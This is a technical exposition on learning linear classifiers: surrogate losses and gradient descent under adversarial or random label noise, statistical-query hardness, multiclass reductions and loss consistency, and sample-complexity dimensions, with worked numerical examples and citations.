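Ben-David and Simon's hardness result applies to this minimiser, so finding it is NP-hard when γ may shrink as the dimension grows. Without a limit on the length of w, the problem is ERM again. Multiplying w by a large enough number makes z exceed ρ for every correctly classified example, so the smallest average ramp loss equals the smallest fraction of errors.

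Gradient descent can still run on a smooth bounded loss, but its result depends on where it starts. Bartlett and colleagues analyse the sigmoid loss, 1 − tanh(kz) with k a positive constant, which is calibrated and has the same ψ(θ) = θ as the hinge loss. In the outlier example with k = 1, the average sigmoid loss approaches its lowest value, 0.2, as w grows, so minimising it gives the correct sign. But the slope at w = 0 is positive, as it was for the convex losses. Gradient descent with small steps from zero therefore makes w negative and stops at a local minimum near w = −0.048, where the loss is 0.97 and the error is 90%. It finds the correct sign only if it starts above about w = 0.048.

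Long and Servedio note that their theorem on boosting doesn't cover Yoav Freund's Boost-By-Majority and BrownBoost, which use non-convex losses. Other boosters replace the weighted vote with a branching program, which sends examples along different paths according to the base classifiers' outputs. Some of these provably tolerate random classification noise at any rate below ½, and they classify the four-example dataset perfectly when the noise rate is below ¼.

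One compromise is to solve a sequence of convex problems, weighting the examples so that the loss resembles the error count. *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) starts from a convex loss made of two straight lines. Dividing each example's loss by the size of its score would give the error count minus a constant, but the loss would no longer be convex. The algorithm computes the weights from a separate vector v, so the loss remains convex in w, the vector being learned. If the halfspace has a margin and v is chosen suitably, the algorithm reaches an error of η + ε, the usual guarantee for Massart noise, where η is the largest label-flip rate.

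## How close gradient descent comes to the best halfspace

When the inputs follow a Gaussian or similar distribution, gradient descent can find a halfspace whose error is at most a constant times opt, even if an adversary chooses which labels are wrong. The proof requires a non-convex loss. The usual convex losses have weaker guarantees, though for Gaussian inputs their error bound is worse only by a factor that grows slowly as opt shrinks.

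We start with homogeneous halfspaces, which depend only on the direction of the weight vector w. Under Gaussian inputs, two halfspaces whose weight vectors form an angle of θ radians disagree on a fraction θ/π of inputs. If w* is the best halfspace, with error opt, then any w at angle θ to it has error at most opt + θ/π. An angle of 0.1 radians, just under six degrees, adds at most 3.2 percentage points to the error.

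### Why the error count gives no gradient

As in the earlier example with a single weight, the gradient of the error count is zero almost everywhere, because small changes in w rarely move the boundary past an example. The risk over the Gaussian distribution changes smoothly with w, but its gradient depends on the labels of points exactly on the boundary, and a finite sample almost never contains such points.

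With a smooth surrogate loss φ, every example contributes to the gradient. SGD draws an example (x, y) and updates

w ← w − β·φ′(y(w·x))·yx,

where β is the step size. For the logistic loss with the natural logarithm, this becomes

w ← w + β·yx / (1 + exp(y(w·x))).

The Perceptron also adds multiples of yx, but only after mistakes. Here every example contributes, with a weight near 1 if w misclassifies it by a wide margin, ½ if it lies on the boundary, and near 0 if w classifies it correctly by a wide margin.

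### Convex losses and the √opt guarantee

Frei, Cao and Gu (2020), in *Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces with Gradient Descent via Soft Margins*, gave what they believe is the first guarantee for gradient descent on the logistic or hinge loss under adversarial label noise. It depends on how many inputs lie near the best boundary. Let w* have length 1, and define

m(γ) = P( |w*·x| ≤ γ ).

If the inputs are log-concave with mean zero and variance 1 in every direction, m(γ) is at most 2γ. For Gaussian inputs it is about 0.8γ.

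The argument is simplest for the hinge loss and inputs of length at most B. Under the weight vector w*/γ,

- the examples that w* misclassifies, a fraction opt, have a loss of at most 1 + B/γ each;
- those it classifies correctly but within γ of the boundary have a loss of at most 1;
- the rest have no loss.

The average loss is therefore at most (1 + B/γ)·opt + m(γ). As before, this also bounds the hinge minimiser's error. Shrinking γ raises the first term and lowers the second. The best γ is of order √opt, which gives an error of order √opt. The logistic loss and unbounded inputs with light tails add logarithmic factors. Gradient descent gets within ε of this bound in a number of steps polynomial in d, 1/ε and 1/opt.

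The earlier margin guarantee, (1 + 1/γ)·opt_γ, does not help here because it gives every example near the boundary the full weight 1 + 1/γ, and a Gaussian distribution puts too many examples there. Even the better argument gives a weak bound. For Gaussian inputs and opt = 1%, the best γ is about 0.27, which guarantees only that the hinge minimiser's error is at most about 22%.

Frei and colleagues' bound improves when fewer inputs lie near the boundary. If m(γ) is at most of order γ^p, the bound is of order opt^(p/(1+p)). Ignoring constants, when opt is 1% this is 10% for p = 1 and 3.2% for p = 3.

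### Where logistic regression gets stuck

Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022) show in *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss* that the error is sometimes truly of order √opt. In their example, the inputs lie in the plane and the best boundary is the vertical axis. Most of the data is uniform on a disc and correctly labelled. Two small squares, about as far out as the edge of the disc, contain the wrongly labelled points. Some extra correctly labelled data lies in two strips of width √opt along the axis, one to the right of its upper half and one to the left of its lower half.

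The wrong labels limit the minimiser's length to order 1/√opt. At that length, the logistic loss is still substantial on correctly classified examples within √opt of the boundary, and tilting w reduces the loss on both strips. Tilting also raises the loss on the rest of the data, but not enough to prevent a tilt of order √opt. Ji and colleagues prove that the minimiser's error is at least √opt/(60π). This bound exceeds opt only when opt is below about 0.003%, so the example shows more about how the error scales than about its size at ordinary noise rates.

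The strips make the density of the inputs jump at the boundary. Ji and colleagues show that logistic regression does much better if the density changes gradually with direction. Let w be the logistic minimiser, L its length and θ its angle to w*. The loss of w is no higher than that of a vector of the same length in the direction of w*, and from this they derive

c₁·Lθ² ≤ c₂·Lθ·opt + c₃·θ/L,

for constants c₁, c₂ and c₃. The left side is the price of the tilt. It misclassifies a fraction of about θ of the clean examples, with scores wrong by about Lθ. The term with opt is the most that the tilt can gain on mislabelled examples. The last term is the most it can gain on correctly classified ones, and it is small because gains on one side of the boundary nearly cancel losses on the other. Dividing by Lθ shows that θ is at most of order opt + 1/L². Since L is at least of order 1/√opt, θ is of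 order opt.

Without the smoothness condition, the last term is c₃/L. The inequality then allows θ to be of order 1/L, or √opt, as in the example with strips.

A Gaussian looks the same in every direction, so the last term is zero for Gaussian inputs. The tails add a logarithmic factor, so logistic regression has an error of order opt·ln(1/opt).

The last term is also zero for the loss max(0, −z), because this loss is zero on correctly classified examples. However, w = 0 minimises it. Ji and colleagues avoid this solution by training in two phases. They run logistic regression to find a unit vector v within an angle of about √opt of w*, then run SGD on max(0, −z) with the constraint w·v ≥ 1, which keeps w away from zero. One of the resulting vectors has an expected error of order opt·ln(1/opt) + ε for any log-concave inputs, with no smoothness condition, using about d/ε² examples.

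### A limit for every convex loss

Part of the logarithm is unavoidable with a convex loss, even for Gaussian inputs. The simplest example is the linear loss, whose minimiser, for a fixed length, points in the direction of the average of yx. With clean labels this average is 0.80·w*. Flipping 1% of the labels can move it by at most 0.058 in any direction, and flipping the labels of the inputs furthest out in that direction moves it most. The angle between the minimiser and w* is then at most 0.073, and the error is at most 3.3%. An adversary can come close to this bound by choosing a direction u perpendicular to w* and flipping the label whenever |u·x| is above 2.33 and u·x has the same sign as w*·x. This flips 1% of the labels and gives the averaged classifier an error of about 2.9%.

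As opt shrinks, the adversary can use inputs further out, at a distance of order √ln(1/opt). The error is therefore of order opt·√ln(1/opt). Frei and colleagues note that Kalai and colleagues had proved a bound of this order for averaging when the inputs are uniform on a sphere.

In *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (2020), Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues prove that every non-increasing convex loss has the same weakness. A single arrangement of Gaussian inputs and wrong labels makes them all fail. It flips the labels of inputs beyond some distance Z from the origin, except in a region chosen so that the flipped examples pull w to one side. A convex loss is at least as steep on misclassified examples as on correct ones, so this sideways pull is at least of order opt·Z. The clean examples pull back only in proportion to the tilt θ. The gradient therefore can't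 vanish until θ is of order opt·Z, where Z is of order √ln(1/opt) for Gaussian inputs.

Heavier tails let the adversary corrupt the labels of points further from the origin. The minimiser's error can be of order opt·ln(1/opt) for log-concave inputs, and of order opt^(1−1/s) when the density in the plane falls like 1/r^(2+s) at distance r from the origin, for s > 2.

These results concern very small values of opt. If 1% of the inputs lie beyond Z, the constants in the proof rule out only angles below about 0.001, which correspond to a disagreement of less than 0.04%.

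### A loss that ignores distant examples

Diakonikolas and colleagues avoid the limit with a sigmoid loss. They keep w at length 1 and use

φ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(z/σ)),

which is near 1 for wrong predictions and near 0 for correct ones. The width σ determines how gradual the change is. For each example, the algorithm computes

w ← w + β·s(w·x)·y·(x − (w·x)w)

and rescales w to length 1. The vector x − (w·x)w is the part of x perpendicular to w, so each step only turns w. The weight s(w·x) is the steepness of the loss,

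s(a) = exp(−|a|/σ) / (σ·(1 + exp(−|a|/σ))²).

An example's weight in the gradient is 1/(4σ) on the boundary and falls off exponentially with distance from it. At a distance of 5σ, the weight is less than 3% of its value on the boundary, whether or not w classifies the example correctly. Outliers far from the boundary therefore have hardly any influence.

A non-convex loss can have bad local minima, as the sigmoid loss did in the outlier example. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that this does not happen when the inputs are well-behaved. Wherever the gradient is close to zero, w is close to either w* or −w*, and a held-out sample shows which.

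To see why, suppose w is at angle θ to w*. Let a = w·x, and let b be the coordinate of x in the direction in which w would have to turn to reach w*. The clean label of x is the sign of

a·cos θ + b·sin θ.

Only examples with |a| up to a few times σ have much weight. A clean example turns w towards w* whenever |b| is larger than |a|/tan θ, because its label is then the sign of b. If θ is several times σ, few of the weighted clean examples turn w the wrong way, and their pull is small because |b| is below that threshold. The combined pull of the clean examples is then at least a constant that doesn't depend on σ, because the fraction of inputs near the boundary is proportional to σ and their weights are proportional to 1/σ.

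The mislabelled examples are a fraction opt of the data. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their contribution to the gradient is at most a constant times √(opt/σ). If σ is a large enough multiple of opt, this is too small to cancel the contribution of the correctly labelled examples, so the gradient can be nearly zero only where the angle θ between w and w* is at most a constant times σ (or w is that close to −w*). Setting σ to the smallest multiple of opt that works gives an error of order opt.

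A smaller σ would locate the boundary more precisely, but the mislabelled examples could then make up most of the data near it. Since opt is unknown, the algorithm tries different values of σ and keeps the halfspace with the lowest held-out error. It needs about d/ε⁴ examples to reach an error of O(opt) + ε.

The proof uses three properties of the inputs, which must hold in every two-dimensional projection:

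- The density is at least some constant near the origin, so there are enough clean examples close to any boundary.
- The density is bounded above, so few inputs pull the wrong way, and a small angle means a small disagreement.
- The tails are light enough to limit the pull of mislabelled examples with large |b|.

Gaussian, log-concave and some heavy-tailed distributions qualify. A distribution on the corners of a hypercube doesn't, because its projections have no density.

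### Re-fitting near the boundary

Before the sigmoid method, the way to reach an error of order opt was localisation, which Awasthi, Balcan and Long (2013) introduced for this problem in *The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise*. It starts from a rough halfspace and repeats two steps:

1. Keep only the examples in a band around the current boundary.
2. Minimise a hinge loss on them, searching only near the current w, then narrow the band.

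Each round only has to get most of the band right. If the band contains 10% of the inputs and the new halfspace misclassifies a tenth of them, those errors affect 1% of all inputs. But narrowing the band also concentrates the noise. When opt is 1%, an adversary can put all the wrong labels inside the band. They then make up 3% of a band that contains a third of the inputs, but half of a band that contains 2%. The rounds must therefore stop when the band's share of the inputs is a moderate multiple of opt, so the final error is also a multiple of opt. Choosing σ for the sigmoid loss involves the same trade-off, but training with a given σ needs no separate rounds.

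Localisation takes about log(1/opt) rounds, each with its own convex problem. Diakonikolas and colleagues consider the early versions too complicated to be practical. Shen's *On the Power of Localized Perceptron for Label-Optimal Learning of Halfspaces* (2020) replaces the convex problems with Perceptron-like updates. The learner also chooses which inputs to have labelled, so it needs fewer labels, and its error is still O(opt) + ε.

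### The guarantees at opt = 1%

The last column of this table sets every hidden constant to 1 and leaves out ε, so it shows only how the bounds scale.

| Method | Inputs | Order of the error | At opt = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the logistic or hinge loss | log-concave | √opt | 10% |
| Logistic regression | Gaussian | opt·ln(1/opt) | 4.6% |
| Logistic regression, then max(0, −z) | log-concave | opt·ln(1/opt) | 4.6% |
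| Lower limit for any convex loss | Gaussian | opt·√ln(1/opt) | 2.1% |
| SGD on the sigmoid loss | log-concave | opt | 1% |
| Localisation | log-concave | opt | 1% |

The hidden constants can reverse the ranking of the two methods' bounds. The constants in the proof by Diakonikolas and colleagues are so large that, for Gaussian inputs, the theorem is informative only when opt is below about one in four billion. Calculating the same two pulls exactly for Gaussian inputs gives a much better bound of about 5% at opt = 1%, with σ = 0.04, but this is still worse than the 3.3% bound for averaging yx. The sigmoid's bound is smaller only when opt is below about one in 100,000. These are upper bounds, so they don't show which method would do better on a given dataset.

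Under assumptions about the inputs, gradient descent finds a halfspace with error at most C·opt + ε, where opt is the error of the best halfspace and C is a constant. More data and more steps shrink ε, but the guarantee still allows an excess of (C − 1)·opt over the best halfspace. With C = 5, an opt of 1% gives a useful bound of 5%, but an opt of 10% gives a bound of 50%, which is no better than guessing. If the learning with errors (LWE) problem is hard, no algorithm can guarantee an error of opt + ε for Gaussian inputs in time polynomial in both the dimension d and 1/ε.

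### Halfspaces with a threshold

Appending a constant coordinate to each input, the usual way to make a halfspace with a threshold homogeneous, breaks the assumption that the inputs are Gaussian, because the extended inputs all lie in one hyperplane. Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues (2022), in *Learning General Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise via Online Gradient Descent*, report that the sigmoid method fails for general halfspaces and replace its single loss with a sequence of losses.

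The threshold itself is easy to estimate. If 10% of the labels are positive and opt is 1%, the best halfspace labels between 9% and 11% of the inputs positive, so for Gaussian inputs and a w of length 1, t is between 1.23 and 1.34. The direction is harder. Consider all the inputs for which w·x lies in some interval, and average y times the part of x perpendicular to w. If w = w* and the labels are clean, this average is zero for every interval, because the label depends only on w*·x and the perpendicular part is independent of it with mean zero. Wrong labels can raise the length of the average to at most

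4√e·opt·√ln(1 + q/opt),

where q is the probability of the interval.

If w is too far from w*, at least one interval violates this limit. When the angle between them is θ, one such interval is centred at t·cos θ and extends sin θ to either side. Most of the true boundary, projected onto w, falls in this interval. The average over the interval also points partly towards w*, so adding a multiple of it to w turns w towards w*. The algorithm repeatedly finds an interval that violates the limit and takes such a step. It uses about d/opt² examples, and after a number of rounds polynomial in log(1/opt), its error is at most a constant times opt. An earlier algorithm by Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart also reached an error of order opt, but its running time was a polynomial of unspecified degree.

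Racca, Sanyal and Singhal (2026), in *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning*, built on this method to learn under differential privacy, which requires that replacing any one training example hardly changes the distribution of the output. Their learner runs a private version of the 2022 algorithm for several guesses of opt and privately selects one of the results on fresh data. For Gaussian inputs, its error is at most C·opt + ε, and up to logarithmic factors it needs about

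d/ε² + d/(pε)

examples, where p is the privacy parameter and smaller values mean stricter privacy. With d = 100, ε = 0.01 and p = 1, the terms are a million and 10,000, so privacy adds about 1%. Racca and colleagues also give private learners that reach opt + ε, but these need d^(O(1/ε²)) examples, as polynomial regression does without privacy.

### Checking the inputs in polynomial time

Testable learning, in which the algorithm may return no hypothesis if the inputs look unsuitable, is also much easier when the target is O(opt) + ε. *Efficient Testable Learning of Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (2023) gives an algorithm that reaches this target for homogeneous halfspaces in time polynomial in d and 1/ε. Unlike the moment tests for opt + ε, its checks use the labels as well as the inputs. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (2024) extends the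 approach to halfspaces with a threshold and gives an error bound that does not depend on the dimension.

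## Linear prediction with more than two classes

A linear classifier for k classes has k weight vectors w₁, …, w_k. On input x it computes the scores w₁·x, …, w_k·x and outputs the class with the highest score. Ties go to the lowest-numbered class. A constant coordinate in x again replaces the thresholds. The last layer of a neural network classifier usually works this way. With two classes, only the sign of (w₁ − w₂)·x matters, so the classifier is a halfspace.

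In the realizable case, linear programming still finds a perfect classifier. For each example x with label y, the classifier must satisfy w_y·x > w_j·x for every other class j, which gives k − 1 linear inequalities in the dk unknown weights. Ten thousand examples with ten classes give 90,000 inequalities.

When no perfect classifier exists, ERM is NP-hard because it contains the binary problem. A hard binary dataset with labels 1 and 2 can be treated as a k-class dataset in which classes 3 to k never appear, so predicting any of those classes is always a mistake. Where a k-class classifier predicts 1 or 2, the halfspace with weights w₁ − w₂ makes the same prediction, so the halfspace makes no more mistakes than the classifier. A fast k-class minimiser would therefore find the best halfspace. The same argument extends the gap theorem for halfspaces to k classes.

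The number of examples depends on the Natarajan dimension, which extends the VC dimension to more than two labels. It is the size of the largest set of points that has two labellings, different at every point, such that for every subset some hypothesis follows the first labelling on the subset and the second on the rest. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems*, prove that it is at most dk for the multiclass linear class, and cite a lower bound of (d − 1)(k − 1). With 100 features and 10 classes, it lies between 891 and 1,000, compared with 100 for a homogeneous halfspace. For a class of Natarajan dimension D, Daniely, Sabato and colleagues (2013), in *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle*, state that every learner needs at least order

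(D + ln(1/δ))/ε²

examples in the worst case, and that ERM needs at most order (D·ln k + ln(1/δ))/ε². Ten classes therefore need roughly ten times as much data as two, and perhaps a further factor of ln 10, or 2.3.

### Random label noise with three classes

With two classes, random classification noise is comparatively easy to handle, because it only shrinks the averages that a statistical query (SQ) algorithm uses. With k classes, a noise matrix H gives the probability H_ij that an example of true class i appears with label j. Diakonikolas, Ma and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Query Hardness of Multiclass Linear Classification with Random Classification Noise* that no efficient SQ algorithm can learn linear classifiers under this noise, even with only three classes and even when given H.

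The correction for two classes does extend to some matrices. For any function φ of the input, let a_i be the average of φ(x) when we count only examples of true class i, and b_j the same for observed label j. Then

b_j = a₁H₁j + a₂H₂j + … + a_kH_kj,

which is k equations in k unknowns. If 20% of the labels change, each to one of nine other classes with equal probability, solving these equations magnifies errors in the averages by at most about 1.3. The magnification grows as H gets closer to having no inverse, and some harmless-looking matrices have none:

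| True class | Observed as 1 | Observed as 2 | Observed as 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

In each row, the true class is the most likely label by at least 0.1. The true classifier is therefore still the best predictor, and ERM would come within ε of its error with on the order of dk/ε² examples. But the third row is the average of the other two, so an equal mixture of inputs from classes 1 and 2 has the same label distribution as class 3. To a learner that can't separate class 1 from class 2, the labels therefore appear unrelated to the inputs.

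Diakonikolas and colleagues build inputs for which this separation is hard:

1. Choose a secret direction v in N dimensions. In all directions perpendicular to v, the inputs are standard Gaussian.
2. Define two distributions along v, A₁ and A₂, each a Gaussian restricted to thin, evenly spaced slices. In a central region, shift the slices of A₂ slightly so that they miss those of A₁. Outside this region, the two distributions are identical.
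3. Draw each input from A₁ or A₂ with equal probability. Its true class is 1 on the central slices of A₁, 2 on those of A₂, and 3 outside the central region.
4. Draw the observed label from the table.

The inputs with observed label 1 then follow A₁ exactly. In the central region they come from A₁'s half of the data at a rate of 0.6, and outside it they come from all the data at a rate of 0.3, which gives the same density. Likewise, the inputs with label 2 follow A₂, and those with label 3 follow an equal mixture of A₁ and A₂. Roughly the first N^0.99 moments of A₁ and A₂ are extremely close to those of a Gaussian. An SQ algorithm therefore learns almost nothing from a query unless the query depends on a direction close to v, and there are exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions to try.

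A good learner would distinguish these data from random labels. If the labels were independent of the inputs, with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the lowest possible error would be 60%, achieved by always predicting 3. If the central region holds 10% of the inputs, the true classifier has an error of 58%. A learner guaranteed to come within 1% of opt would therefore get below 60%, showing that the labels depend on the inputs.

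The true classes are not linear in these inputs, but a polynomial in v·x can be positive on exactly the chosen slices. Expanding the features makes the classifier linear, as in Tiegel's construction for halfspaces. The polynomial's degree grows with the number of central slices, and with it the number d of expanded features. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore use only about ε√N central slices, spaced 1/√N apart, so that the central region contains a fraction of about ε of the inputs. Up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, an SQ algorithm that reaches error opt + ε then needs either

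exp( (ln d / ε)^1.98 )

queries or a query whose tolerance is at most the reciprocal of this. For fixed ε, that is more than any fixed power of d. (The paper's theorem has an extra factor of ln d in the exponent, which the parameters in its proof don't support.)

With more classes, efficient SQ algorithms cannot achieve even weak guarantees. In a second construction, an example from any of the classes 1 to k − 1 appears with label k slightly more often than one time in k, and otherwise keeps its label. Examples from class k get nearly uniform random labels. The central region now contains almost all the data, so opt is only slightly above 1/k, but an efficient SQ algorithm again cannot distinguish the observed labels from random ones. With 100 classes, changing about 1% of the labels is enough to prevent such an algorithm from doing noticeably better than the 99% error of random guessing.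 About 3C classes are enough to rule out an error of C·opt for a constant C, even when the true class is the most likely label by a margin of order 1/C. In both results, an SQ algorithm would need about d^((log d)^0.99) queries, or a tolerance as small as the reciprocal of that number, to do better.

Like the SQ bounds for halfspaces, these bounds don't rule out an algebraic algorithm. They also use specially constructed inputs. For Gaussian inputs, *Robust Learning of Multi-index Models via Iterative Subspace Approximation* (2025) gives a learner that tolerates label noise. But according to *Polynomial-Time Robust Multiclass Linear Classification under Gaussian Marginals* (2026), the only earlier algorithm with error O(opt) + ε needs d·2^(poly(k/ε)) examples, which is exponential in the number of classes.

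Learning can be much easier when the data are clustered. Adhikari and Zeng (2026), in *Efficient and Noise-Tolerant PAC Learning of Multiclass Linear Classifiers*, assume that the inputs come from a mixture of bounded-variance distributions and that the classes are separated by a margin. Their algorithm first uses the clusters to discard suspicious examples, then minimises a multiclass hinge loss. It runs in polynomial time and needs on the order of k²(d·log d + log k) examples, even if an adversary corrupts a constant fraction of them.

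### Splitting the problem into binary ones

Many practitioners reduce the problem to binary classification. One-versus-rest trains k binary classifiers, each to separate one class from all the others, and predicts the class with the highest score. All-pairs trains a binary classifier for each of the k(k − 1)/2 pairs of classes, using only the examples from those two classes, and predicts the class that wins the most comparisons.

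One-versus-rest can turn a realizable problem into a non-realizable one. Put classes 1, 2 and 3 at x = −1, 0 and 1 on a line. The joint scores

−2x − 1, 0 and 2x − 1

classify all three correctly. But a halfspace on a line is positive on one side of a threshold and negative on the other, so it can't separate the point 0 from both −1 and 1. If class 2 has 20% of the data and the other classes have 40% each, the best halfspace for "class 2 against the rest" always answers "rest" and has an error of 20%. The reduction has created an approximation error that the original problem didn't have, and with it a binary search problem that linear programming can't solve.

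Whether the final prediction is wrong depends on how we train the scores. If we fit each score by least squares, with a target of +1 for its class and −1 for the rest, the three scores are −x − 0.2, −0.6 and x − 0.2. At x = 0 they are −0.2, −0.6 and −0.2, so class 2 has the lowest score and the combined classifier has an error of 20%. The logistic loss happens to work here, because classes 1 and 3 are each separable from the rest and their scores at x = 0 fall without limit during training.

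All-pairs can classify this example correctly, since any two of the points are separable. It can also reproduce any joint linear classifier, because if we compare classes i and j with the halfspace w_i − w_j, the class with the highest score wins all k − 1 of its comparisons.

*Multiclass Learning Approaches* (Daniely, Sabato and Shalev-Shwartz, 2012) compares these methods with two others. A tree has a halfspace at each branching point and a class at each leaf. An output code gives each class a pattern of answers to l binary questions, such as "is the class 1, 4 or 7?". It predicts the class whose pattern best matches the outputs of l halfspaces. The sample sizes in this table omit logarithmic factors. One-versus-rest uses only the yes-or-no outputs of its halfspaces.

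| Method | What it learns | Examples needed grow like | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-versus-rest | k halfspaces | dk | at least that of the joint rule |
| Tree | k − 1 halfspaces | dk | at least that of the joint rule |
| Joint linear rule | k weight vectors | dk | at least that of all-pairs |
| All-pairs | k(k − 1)/2 halfspaces | dk² | at most that of the joint rule |
| Random output code | l halfspaces | dl | no fixed order |

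The joint rule never has worse approximation error than trees, which is surprising because the two need similar amounts of data. To see why, we can score each leaf by summing one term for each halfspace on the path to it. The term is w·x if the path takes the positive branch and −w·x otherwise, multiplied by a factor that shrinks very quickly with depth. When we compare two leaves, the terms from the shared part of their paths cancel, and the term at the split outweighs all the later ones. On any finite set of points that avoids the boundaries, the highest-scoring leaf is therefore the one the tree would choose.

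Random trees and codes do badly when the number of classes k is much larger than the dimension d. Suppose no class has more than 10/k of the data, and we use a halfspace to separate a random half of the classes from the other half. This is much like predicting a coin toss for each class, and a halfspace in d dimensions can't fit many more than d coin tosses. Daniely and colleagues prove that the halfspace's error is close to 50% for any such distribution. A tree with this halfspace at its root has an error close to 50% or worse. A tree whose splits put similar classes together may avoid the problem.

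Daniely and colleagues recommend the joint rule over one-versus-rest and trees once there are enough examples to learn it, and all-pairs when there are many more than dk² examples. However, their comparison leaves out differences in optimisation error. With noisy data, ERM is intractable for all of these methods, and a lower opt is of little use if the heuristic's error is far above it. In experiments that Daniely and colleagues cite, Rifkin and Klautau (2004) found little difference between the methods when the binary classifiers were support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel. A kernel this flexible can separate class 2 from its neighbours, which removes the main disadvantage of one-versus-rest.

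### Training all the scores together

The two standard losses for a joint linear rule generalise the hinge and logistic losses. Write s_j for the score of class j. On an example with label y, the Crammer–Singer loss is

max( 0, 1 + (largest s_j with j ≠ y) − s_y ),

which is zero when the correct class leads by at least 1. Softmax cross-entropy is

−ln( e^(s_y) / (e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_k)) ).

The Crammer–Singer loss and the cross-entropy are both convex in the weights, and minimising either leads to a perfect classifier when one exists. In the example with three points, the joint scores above have zero Crammer–Singer loss, and multiplying them by a large constant brings the cross-entropy as close to zero as we like. A misclassified example has a Crammer–Singer loss of at least 1 and a cross-entropy of at least ln 2, so an average loss close enough to zero rules out training mistakes.

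The losses differ in consistency when labels are noisy. A multiclass loss is consistent if minimising its expected value over all possible score functions gives the Bayes classifier, which predicts the most likely class at every input. This is the multiclass version of calibration. *On the Consistency of Multiclass Classification Methods* (Tewari and Bartlett, 2007) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for consistency for a large family of methods, and shows that a consistent binary method can become inconsistent when extended to more classes.

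The Crammer–Singer loss is an example. At some input, let the leading class have probability p and lead the second-highest score by g. If the label is the leading class, the loss is at least 1 − g, and if it is any other class, the loss is at least 1 + g. The expected loss is therefore at least

p(1 − g) + (1 − p)(1 + g) = 1 + (1 − 2p)g.

If no class has a probability above ½, scoring one class above the others can't reduce the expected Crammer–Singer loss below 1, its value when all the scores are equal. With probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, only equal scores minimise the loss. The tie then goes to class 1, giving an error of 70%, whereas predicting class 3 would give 60%. This can't happen with two classes, because one always has a probability above ½ unless they are equally likely. With more classes, minimising the loss still identifies the most likely class wherever its probability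 is above ½.

Softmax cross-entropy is consistent because its expected value is smallest when the softmax probabilities equal the true ones, which gives the most likely class the highest score. One-versus-rest with the logistic loss is also consistent, since the best score for a class of probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), which increases with p. With the hinge loss, the best score for every class with a probability below ½ is −1, so one-versus-rest has the same problem as Crammer–Singer: all classes tie when each has a probability below ½.

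As with two classes, consistency guarantees little for linear scores on a fixed set of features. In one example, five classes lie at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on a line, with 10% of the data in the middle class and 22.5% in each of the others. Minimising the Crammer–Singer loss finds a joint linear rule that classifies all five points correctly. One-versus-rest with the logistic loss, although consistent, misclassifies the middle class. By symmetry, the best linear score for that class is a constant, ln(0.1/0.9), or about −2.2. The two neighbouring classes score about −1.5 at x = 0, so the rule predicts one of them instead.

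When the labels have random noise, the SQ lower bounds apply to most gradient methods whichever of these losses they minimise.

### Perfect minimisers that need different amounts of data

With two classes, every ERM rule needs about the same number of examples, so it doesn't matter which of several tied minimisers an algorithm returns. With many classes, the choice can matter a great deal. Daniely and colleagues showed this in 2013 with an example that can be described as a secret club. Each input is a person. A member's label is the complete membership list, and a non-member's label is "none". The hypothesis class contains one hypothesis for every possible membership list, including the empty one.

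Suppose there are 1,000 people, all equally likely to be drawn, and the club has no members, so every training label is "none". One ERM rule outputs the empty club, which is correct. Another outputs the club made up of everyone missing from the sample. This also fits the training data perfectly, but it is wrong about every person not yet seen. Its error is at least 90% after 100 examples, and reducing it to 5% takes about 3,000.

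The first rule predicts only labels that have appeared in the sample, or "none". If the club has members, seeing one of them is enough to identify the whole list, so the rule can be wrong only if the sample contains no members. That is unlikely unless members are rare, in which case the error is small. The rule needs at most ln(1/δ)/ε examples, or 60 for 5% error with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of people. With infinitely many people, the second rule may never learn.

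The Natarajan dimension of this class is 1, so it doesn't explain the second rule's failure, but the graph dimension does. The graph dimension is the size of the largest set of points that has a reference labelling such that, for every subset, some hypothesis agrees with the labelling on that subset and disagrees with it on the rest of the set. In the club example, the reference labelling is "none" for everyone, and the graph dimension is 1,000. Daniely and colleagues prove that the graph dimension determines how many examples the worst ERM rule needs in the realizable case, up to a factor of ln(1/ε). The graph dimension is at most 4.67·log₂ k times the Natarajan dimension. The gap is so large in the example because there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible membership lists, and so more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labels.

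Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz show that the gap also occurs for some linear classes. They consider classifiers with a single weight vector w of length D and a score w·Ψ(x, y) for each of the k labels y, where Ψ is a fixed function that computes features from the input and label together. For some choices of Ψ, some ERM rules need order D·ln k/ε examples in the realizable case, while the rule that chooses the w with the largest margin needs only D·ln(1/ε)/ε. At most D training examples determine this w, so the number of labels doesn't affect the bound.

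One case resembles a method for reading words of t letters from images. The number of labels grows exponentially with t, but the provable gap is only of order ln t, which is about 2.3 for ten letters. For the ordinary class with k weight vectors, the general bounds limit the difference between ERM rules to about a factor of ln k, which is about 7 for 1,000 classes.

For some classes, every ERM rule is a poor choice. In a variant of the club example, the club is known to have exactly 500 members among the 1,000 people, and only non-members are ever drawn. After seeing 100 different non-members, a proper learner must still name 500 of the remaining 900 people as members. It can only guess which ones, so it will wrongly include about 222 of the 500 non-members, an error of about 44%. An improper learner can predict "none" for everyone and make no mistakes, although no hypothesis in the class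 does this. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz prove that in an infinite version of this problem, an improper learner succeeds but no proper learner does, however many examples it sees.

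## Exact solvers and measured gaps between heuristics and the true minimum

On a dataset of 283 examples with three features, logistic regression makes 76 training mistakes. He and Little (2023), in *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem*, searched exhaustively and found that the best halfspace makes 65, so a better optimiser could remove at most 11. Measuring this gap requires a proof that no halfspace makes fewer mistakes, and restarting the heuristic can't provide one.

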